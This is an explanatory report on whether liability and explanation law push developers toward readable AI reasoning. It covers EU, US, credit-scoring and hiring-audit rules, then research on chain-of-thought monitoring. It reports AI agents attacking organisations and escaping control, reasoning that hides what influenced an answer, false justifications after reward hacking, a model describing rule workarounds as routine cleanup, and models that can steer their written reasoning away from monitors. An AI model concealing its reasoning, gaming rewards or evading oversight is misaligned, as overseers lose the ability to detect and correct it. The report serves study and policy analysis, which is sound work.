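The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies received them, and those with the most capable models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists the topics as security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release.

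Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents and for information about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

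Formal investigations may follow. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. The proceedings are expected to focus on the agents' attacks on other organisations, so a fine would not necessarily have anything to do with readable reasoning.

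The companies may also argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the attacks happened during testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release. If the companies are right, a developer could internally run an agent whose reasoning can't be read with little legal risk in Europe, even though agents used internally have caused some of the most serious incidents.

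### Explanations for high-risk uses

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closer to regulating design. It covers systems for "high-risk" purposes, such as deciding who gets a job or a welfare benefit. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the business or authority using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A system that doesn't meet this requirement cannot lawfully go on sale, so the article penalises some kinds of opacity.

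Article 13's effect on the design of language models is less certain. It does not clearly require a chain of thought, let alone a faithful one. A welfare office might be able to interpret a fraud score using good instructions and accuracy figures, even if nobody knew how the model had arrived at the score.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to have the organisation that made it explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A welfare office, for example, could say that the system had flagged an inconsistent address and that an official had then refused the claim. It might need the developer's help to say more. Customers who need that help might prefer systems whose reasoning they can read, but the article puts no direct duty on the developer.

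Neither article has much force yet. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then.

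### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly treats software as a product, and two of its changes matter for opaque AI. Article 9 lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances.

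Eva Gruber, an invented claimant, lives in Innsbruck and buys an AI agent in 2027 to manage her home's energy use. She asks it to cut her heating bill. One January night the agent switches off the boiler's frost protection, a pipe bursts, and the water does €60,000 of damage to her flat. The manufacturer blames a faulty temperature sensor made by another company.

Gruber first has to show that her claim is plausible. She has an app log that records the change at 2:10 a.m. and a plumber's report on the frozen pipe. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting the manufacturer's trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand, if the cost is reasonable.

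If the agent reasons in text, the disclosed records might include "Frost protection uses 9% of the energy. Turning it off meets the target." Gruber can use this as ordinary evidence that the agent ignored an obvious danger, and she may not need a presumption. If the agent reasons internally, the company can hand over the agent's activations without giving her anything she can use. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

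The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under the preamble, a court can accept that causation is excessively difficult to prove without requiring the claimant to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they add to the difficulty. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the sensor had reported a temperature of 12°C. But it cannot use the agent's reasoning to show that the agent relied on that reading. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective for that reason alone.

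This is the closest current law comes to the penalty default that Ayres and Gertner described, because a readable record can save the manufacturer from a presumption it would otherwise face. The effect is limited, however. Gruber could also obtain a presumption of defect by showing that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, whether or not the agent was readable. A court might also regard any large language model as too complex for her, even one that writes out its reasoning.

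The sums may be too small to change a design. Suppose 1,000 customers a year suffer damage like Gruber's and sue, and the manufacturer loses 60% of the cases with a readable agent and 80% with an opaque one. With the opaque agent, it loses 200 more cases a year, which costs it an extra €12 million. That could matter to a small maker of home-energy software, but a frontier developer might gain far more from a cheaper or more capable architecture.

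The presumption also gives a manufacturer a reason to produce reassuring text. If the agent had learned in training to write "Sensor reads 12°C, no risk of frost" regardless of what drove its choice, Gruber would appear to have a clear explanation, and it would count against her. Article 9 gives her access to the record but contains no test of whether the record is faithful. To challenge the record, she might need other evidence, such as the sensor's log or the developer's tests of monitorability.

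The directive stops manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. But only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. Individuals can claim only for certain losses, including injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data. Gori also told Soares that a manufacturer could argue that a product had left its control against the company's will, which raises the question of how much the company had done to prevent the escape.

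A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more of these cases. It dealt with claims based on fault and would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. This would have given defendants a fairly direct reason to keep readable records. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely, so a company attacked by an AI agent must rely on each country's ordinary liability law.

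### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

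One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such behaviour doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. The developer of an opaque model may report fewer of these incidents because it notices fewer.

SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable, though it does not mention chains of thought or latent reasoning. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI put its pledge to accept no further loss of monitorability into its framework, California's attorney general could sue if the company broke it. That risk gives a cautious company a reason to leave such a pledge out. A $1 million penalty is also only 0.5% of the $200 million that the opaque design earned in the earlier example.

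Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than SB 53's, at 72 hours, and it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't mention chains of thought either.

The federal government could still override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state regulation of AI, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so pre-emption would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their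 victory may make a broad federal override less likely.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September. It would create an AI Safety Board and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Neither provision singles out opaque reasoning. But a violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, so the penalty might influence design if the board required developers to make reasoning monitorable.

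### Could a readable model be the safer alternative design?

American product liability law might penalise opacity without any new statute. In many states, a claimant who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Someone injured by an opaque agent could argue that the developer should have sold a model that writes out its reasoning, with a monitor to read it. No American court appears to have ruled on this argument.

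The closest precedent may be the law on car crashes. In *Larsen v General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker could be liable for a design that made a driver's injuries worse, even though the design had not caused the crash. Monitorability similarly gives someone a chance to limit the damage from a model's harmful plan, though it doesn't stop the model from forming one.

If the developer's previous model was easier to monitor and sold well, the developer would struggle to argue in court that a readable design was impossible. The developer could reply that the older model was slower, more expensive or less capable, and the court would have to weigh those drawbacks against the added safety.

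Causation may be harder to prove. The claimant has to show that the alternative design would have prevented or reduced the injury. This requires that the AI's plan would have appeared in its written reasoning, a monitor would have caught it, and someone would have acted in time. A claimant would need evidence like OpenAI's estimate of how early its monitor would have caught the Hugging Face breach, although leaving a monitor switched off looks more like carelessness than a defective design. The argument is also weaker for harmful actions simple enough to need no written plan.

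Some courts may not treat an AI model as a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in *Garcia v Character Technologies*, but that preliminary ruling does not settle the question for other states or other kinds of AI. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so many victims of a cyberattack would need a different claim.

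California's rule is more favourable to claimants. Under *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The claimant doesn't have to prove that a better design existed. A developer that chose an opaque architecture would then need to produce evidence of what it gained and how much monitorability it gave up.

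## Did earlier explanation rules change what firms built?

The newest European and American rules have had little time to influence designs, but older explanation rules have a longer record. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, Europeans gained stronger rights to information about automated decisions in 2018, and New York City began enforcing a requirement to audit hiring software in 2023. These rules are the closest available substitute for an experiment, though none had a control group. The clearest redesign was in Germany, where a credit bureau replaced scores built from about 250 pieces of data with one built from 12. In New York, most of the employers that researchers checked had published no audit results.

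### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the history of the 1976 amendments, whose drafters wanted applicants to learn, for example, that a recent change of job had counted against them. A lender that breaks the Act owes the applicant any actual damages. A court can add punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual suit. In a class action, the limit is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

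Under the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

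A traditional scorecard, which assigns points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up, produces such reasons with almost no extra work. If an applicant lost 60 points for missed payments, 25 for length of residence and 5 for the number of credit cards, the lender lists the first two. A machine-learning model has no such list of points. Its developer can estimate each factor's contribution afterwards without changing the model, for instance by substituting a typical applicant's values and seeing how the score changes, or can restrict the model so that its reasons make more sense.

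The usual restriction is a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a given input rises, if everything else stays the same. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of past customers in each of these groups:

| Loans taken in the past year | Share who defaulted | Prediction with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.5% |
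| 3 | 9% | 9% |

If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 4.8%, an unconstrained model will turn down a person with one recent loan and accept an otherwise identical person with two. The refusal letter would truthfully list "number of recent loans", and the applicant would conclude that they should borrow less, even though one more loan would have got them accepted. The constraint prevents predicted risk from falling as the number of recent loans rises. The simplest way to satisfy it is to average the two groups' risks, which gives both 4.5%, so the lender accepts both. This removes noise if the drop in risk was a fluke, but loses some accuracy if it was real.

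A monotonic constraint fixes only the direction of an input's effect, so the model can still combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody could work through by hand.

A patent from Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, provides some direct evidence that the Act influenced design. *Optimizing Neural Networks for Risk Assessment* describes adjusting a neural network until each input has a monotonic relationship with the predicted risk, so that the network can supply the reasons a lender must give. The patent doesn't show how many lenders use the method. By contrast, Upstart, an online lending company subject to the same law, built models with more than a thousand variables.

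The survival of scorecards is weaker evidence. Lenders adopted them long before machine learning was practical, and they are cheap, stable and familiar to the people who approve them, so we can't tell from their survival alone how much the Act contributed to it.

### What American regulators have since withdrawn

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that the Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they rely on complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) added in a second circular that lenders may not tick a reason on its sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

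CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the agency dropped 67 guidance documents. The consumer law centre NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. The Act and the commentary on accurate reasons remain in force, so a lender still can't lawfully invent a reason, but the withdrawal removed an explicit federal warning that complexity is no excuse.

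In 2011, the Federal Reserve also issued a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, setting out how it expected banks to validate their models, including checking that the designs were sound, and to have independent experts challenge them. Banks could still use complex models, but a bank that couldn't explain one could expect more difficulty with its examiners.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that letter. The new guidance still treats complexity as a source of risk, but interpretability measures are now just one option for checking a model's design, alongside comparison with other models. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel. The OCC, another bank regulator, issued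 the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

The change creates a modest test of whether supervisors' expectations kept large banks on simple models, though eight months is too short a time to tell. If they did, those banks should now move to complex models faster than before, while the pace at lenders outside bank supervision stays the same.

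### What Europe counts as an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can also sue for damages.

For several years, credit bureaus could largely avoid the duty to explain their scores. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that it hadn't calculated the score, and the bureau could say that it hadn't made the decision (Blasek 2025, *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*). German bureaus could also point to a 2014 ruling, under the older law, that protected the scoring formula as a trade secret. They lost the first defence in December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA that calculating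 a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU turned to the content of the explanation. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted that.

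An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought the company should give the woman the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and a list of other scores so that she could check the result. The CJEU instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the procedure is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

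The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The woman had apparently received a tidy account of a score that wasn't the one used against her, which shows why that requirement matters. Yet the ruling gives companies little reason to change how they design their models. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work that out for any model, however opaque, by changing an input and running the model again. If her score would have passed with two more years at the same address, the company can tell her so without knowing why time at an address affects the score.

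National courts have applied the right unevenly. In a ruling published in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, a court held that a bureau must explain which data affected a score and with what weight, and that a person left feeling powerless by an opaque system may claim damages. In another ruling in the database, a court found no duty to explain the logic where the score did not amount to an automated decision, and accepted the trade secret defence.

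### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. It used to have six scores for different industries and dozens more for particular transactions and customers. In March 2026 it replaced the industry scores with a single one. The number of data attributes fell from about 250 to 12, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. People earn points for each criterion and can add them up themselves. Someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion, and someone who has just settled a debt gets 100, rising to 152 after two years.

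This changed the model as well as the paperwork. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reported on the design while SCHUFA was still testing it. In the old system, applying for a credit card could affect six factors at once, which interacted, so SCHUFA could only tell people that the effect depended on the individual case. The designers removed as many interactions as they could, leaving at most two or three factors, and chose criteria whose risk moved in one direction. They dropped some criteria for being hard to explain. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, also ruled out complex AI models because of a "loss of explainability".

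Fresh data would have made the new score better at predicting defaults than the old one, but dropping the awkward criteria to simplify it offset that gain, and SCHUFA expected the two scores to predict about equally well.

Whether the law caused the redesign is disputed. SCHUFA attributes the new score to changes in consumer behaviour and a public wish for control over data, and doesn't mention the courts. It says the project began in 2022, before either EU ruling. Huertas reports that commentators thought the rulings had made greater transparency effectively unavoidable. Blasek lists the rulings, a draft German law and political demands among the pressures on the company.

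PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a court in Wiesbaden had referred the SCHUFA case to Luxembourg in October 2021. The company knew of the threat when it began the change, so the dates don't settle the question in its favour. Most plausibly, the law mattered, as much through the prospect of losing as through any judgment, but a new chief executive and an ageing model made the change easier.

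SCHUFA's voluntary redesign later weakened its defence of the old score in court. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled for a man whom a bank had refused a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA had to rank the factors behind his score and explain how changes in his data would have altered it. The judges saw no plausible reason for secrecy when the company had already announced a fully transparent score.

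SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have adopted the new score, including 8 of its 100 largest score customers. It forecasts that about half of all customers will have done so by the end of 2026. The old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. SCHUFA also planned to exclude models made for individual customers, according to heise online. The man in Wiesbaden was refused a loan because of a score from one of these models.

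Some consumers are still dissatisfied with the simpler model. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, collects complaints from people who still couldn't tell why their score had dropped, including one with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts who scored 695 out of 999. Some had asked SCHUFA and received only general information. These cases were selected because they are striking, so they can't show how common the problem is. According to Blasek, people can now see how many points they lost, but if they ask why a criterion deserves those points, the answer is that the points are based on statistics.

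### Audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The law requires these disclosures but does not require anyone to explain how a tool reaches its scores.

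The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144 but may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, both under 5%. The researchers could not say how many of the rest had broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. An employer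 can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no tool, has an exempt tool or is ignoring the law.

This discretion may also have skewed which audits were published. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had an obvious reason to reconsider whether the law covered it.

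The city did little to check employers' judgements. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department, which had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work well, because candidates who receive no notice may not know they have anything to complain about.

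The penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year could cost an employer more than $500,000. But with a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is only about $5,000. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller examined whether vendors had rebuilt their tools, but vendors had little reason to rebuild them if their customers could declare themselves exempt.

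### When firms redesigned and when they filed paperwork

The three cases differ most in how cheaply a firm could comply without touching its model.

| Rule | Cheapest way to comply | Evidence of redesign |
|---|---|---|
| US credit reasons | Estimate the main factors afterwards | Equifax's patented constraints; no reliable count of lenders |
| GDPR | Rerun the model with different data | SCHUFA's new score; cause disputed |
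| Local Law 144 | Decide that the tool is out of scope | None found |

Credit firms had to explain individual decisions to people who had a reason to challenge them. A bureau that serves 68 million people can either explain a complex model separately to each person who asks, or build one simple enough to need little explanation. That makes the simpler model worth building, particularly after courts have rejected complexity as an excuse. New York's employers, by contrast, needed one document a year, and only if they judged that they needed it.

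SCHUFA also had little to lose by simplifying its score. It already used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs, and better data made up for the lost accuracy. In the developer's calculation described earlier, *g*, the extra profit from the opaque design, was therefore small. Much of the old score's opacity also came from SCHUFA keeping its method secret. None of these cases shows a company giving up a large commercial advantage because it had to explain itself.

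A frontier developer may face the same choice, but a more basic difference from credit scoring is that a list of influential inputs may not reveal what its model was planning. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, found that when the law requires a person to explain a decision, the explanation usually has to show whether and how particular inputs affected the outcome. They concluded that AI systems could generally provide such explanations, though sometimes at considerable cost. For a credit model with 12 named inputs, that may be all an applicant needs. An agent that breaks into a company's servers has read thousands of words of instructions, files and web pages, and an investigator wants to know what it was trying to do.

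Monotonic constraints don't transfer to language models either. A lender knows that more missed payments should never lower the predicted risk, but most of what a language model reads can't be ordered from less to more in this way. The nearest counterpart is a cap on opaque serial depth, which would also restrict the design without guaranteeing that the text the model writes is true.

SCHUFA calculates its score by adding up points, so anyone who has the points can add them up and confirm the result. A chain of thought can't be checked this way, so if a law copied the credit rules and required AI developers to give reasons, the text they supplied would be much harder to check.

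The lessons about enforcement carry over better. Frontier developers, like New York's employers, will use any discretion they are given over whether a rule applies to them, and the EU's Code of Practice already lets a company choose whether its safety case depends on monitoring. A regulator that relies on complaints will also miss most failures of monitorability, since the people at risk from an AI agent usually can't see its reasoning and may not know it exists.

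## How much does a chain of thought reveal?

Nobody can check a chain of thought the way they could check a SCHUFA score, so researchers test it by experiment. Early experiments showed that models' chains of thought often leave out things that influenced their answers. In later tests, monitors that read the reasoning still caught far more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only a model's actions. That advantage now seems to be shrinking. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial drop in how much could be learned from the model's chain of thought.

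### The hint experiments

In the standard experiment, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way. In one version, the prompt included worked examples whose correct answer was always option (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

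*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the method compares similar cases that differ in the hint. If the hint changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning, something outside the written steps must have affected it.

Those two models wrote out their steps only because the prompt told them to. Reasoning models learn to use a chain of thought in training, which might have led them to disclose more of what influences their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of hint, including a professor's supposed opinion and an answer key that the model had apparently obtained without permission. They asked each question with and without the hint and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek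 R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers made disclosure slightly more common at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks where a hint led to a wrong answer that still earned full marks. The models learned to give the wrong answer in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks, they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* points out that the models also wrote false justifications for the wrong answers.

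But all these hints were easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a professor's remark without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the remark. A commenter on the authors' summary argues that the result therefore provides little evidence about dangerous plans that take many steps, such as working out how to behave well in training so as to act differently later.

### When the model has to write

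METR tested this objection in August 2025 by repeating a version of Anthropic's hint experiments with some of the clues made much harder to use. For example, a prompt might give the answer only as the result of a long calculation. A model that can't do the calculation internally has to write it out, and a reader will see it working on something unrelated to the question. When the clues were this hard to use, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used them.

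METR also built a detector that could usually tell from the chain of thought whether a model had used a clue, even when the model had not openly acknowledged it. METR concluded that complete faithfulness is a very demanding standard that most safety analyses may not need.

This finding applies only when the influence or plan that the monitor is looking for requires written reasoning, not just the task as a whole. In the thyroid experiment described earlier, the models needed a chain of thought to reach the diagnosis, but they almost never mentioned that the patient's sex had influenced it. Letting the patient's sex affect the diagnosis was easy enough that the models didn't need to write about it.

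That distinction helps predict which harms a monitor can catch. An agent that has to find a way into an unfamiliar network, choose among several routes and recover from failed attempts will probably write down much of its reasoning. But an agent may favour its developer's products in its recommendations without writing anything about it, because it doesn't need to reason step by step to do so.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

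Barez and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, argue that researchers wrongly treat chains of thought as a way to make models interpretable. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought described it this way. The share was 38% in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and 63% in work on autonomous systems (17 of 27). They found only four papers on law, one of which made the claim.

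Beyond the hint experiments, they argue that a Transformer performs many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought describes one step after another, so the text can't fully describe what happened inside the model. A model may also make an error in its written steps and still give the right answer, which suggests that it did not follow those steps.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful. The usual test counts a chain of thought as faithful only if it mentions the hint, which makes sense only if a model's internal computation can be turned neatly into a narrative. If it can't, every chain of thought has to leave something out, and a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest is false.

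Both sides accept that the text is incomplete, and their disagreement matters mainly for people who want a full explanation. Barez and colleagues are right to worry when a patient asks why a model recommended surgery, because a plausible account could hide the deciding factor. A monitor needs much less, because one incriminating line may be enough, as in the billing example.

### Reading the reasoning compared with watching the actions

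Even an incomplete chain of thought could be worth protecting if monitors do much better with it than without it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured the difference with 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
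- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that depends on one of two theorems, and the monitor has to say which one it used.
- **Outcome-property.** The researchers can establish independently whether the model did something, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. If a monitor catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work, it scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

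In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final answers. More thinking time also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. Most of the leading reasoning models that OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable. But monitorability was very low in a test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear.

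Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. A small model that thought for a long time could be easier to monitor than an equally capable large model that thought briefly, although the small model used more computing power. Reinforcement learning had little effect. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI cautioned that two runs could not rule out a decline at a larger scale.

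These results strongly favour readable reasoning, but they have limits. OpenAI tested mostly its own models, in artificial situations that the models might have recognised as tests. Researchers also have fewer examples of misbehaviour to measure when a model behaves well in tests. But reading the reasoning had a large advantage over watching only the actions, and this advantage appeared across many kinds of task, so it probably isn't an accident of one test.

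### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI ran much the same tests on its new flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors given only the chain of thought scored lower than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors given both the reasoning and the actions also generally did worse.

Much of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It did not close on tests of destructive actions, or on health questions where the patient had offered an opinion.

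The health questions are a modern version of the hint experiment. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion. On this test, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than its predecessor's, while its final answers were more informative because they mentioned the patient's opinion more often.

Astra's wording also changed. When it got around a rule in a coding task, it often described the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor looking for suspicious words would still have less to find.

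The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before its release. It found that people could generally understand the model's raw reasoning, but that it was more compressed than in earlier models and had more phrases with no clear meaning. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning became harder to read late in long tasks.

### Why monitoring may keep getting harder

Two abilities could make a chain of thought less useful even if it stays in plain English. A model might solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less to read. It might also become better at controlling what it writes, which makes the text less trustworthy. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used these two abilities as proxies for monitorability and examined which parts of a model's development affect them.

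Testers measure how well a model reasons without a chain of thought by giving it increasingly difficult problems and preventing it from reasoning in writing. AISI reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve problems that the model solves half the time. Controllability is how often a model follows an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or alternate capital and small letters, while still doing the task.

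| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: obeys instructions about its wording (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 23.2% | 60.9% |
| AISI: obeys a constraint on its wording | Not reported | 48% | Not reported | 93% |
| AISI: maths without written reasoning | Not reported | 3.6 minutes | Not reported | 30.9 minutes |

In one test, OpenAI asked the model Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. Its chain of thought was legible but had nothing to do with the question.

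In March 2026, OpenAI found that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that the models struggled to control what they wrote. Just nine months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the report, AISI now estimates that Astra can solve maths problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model AISI had tested could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

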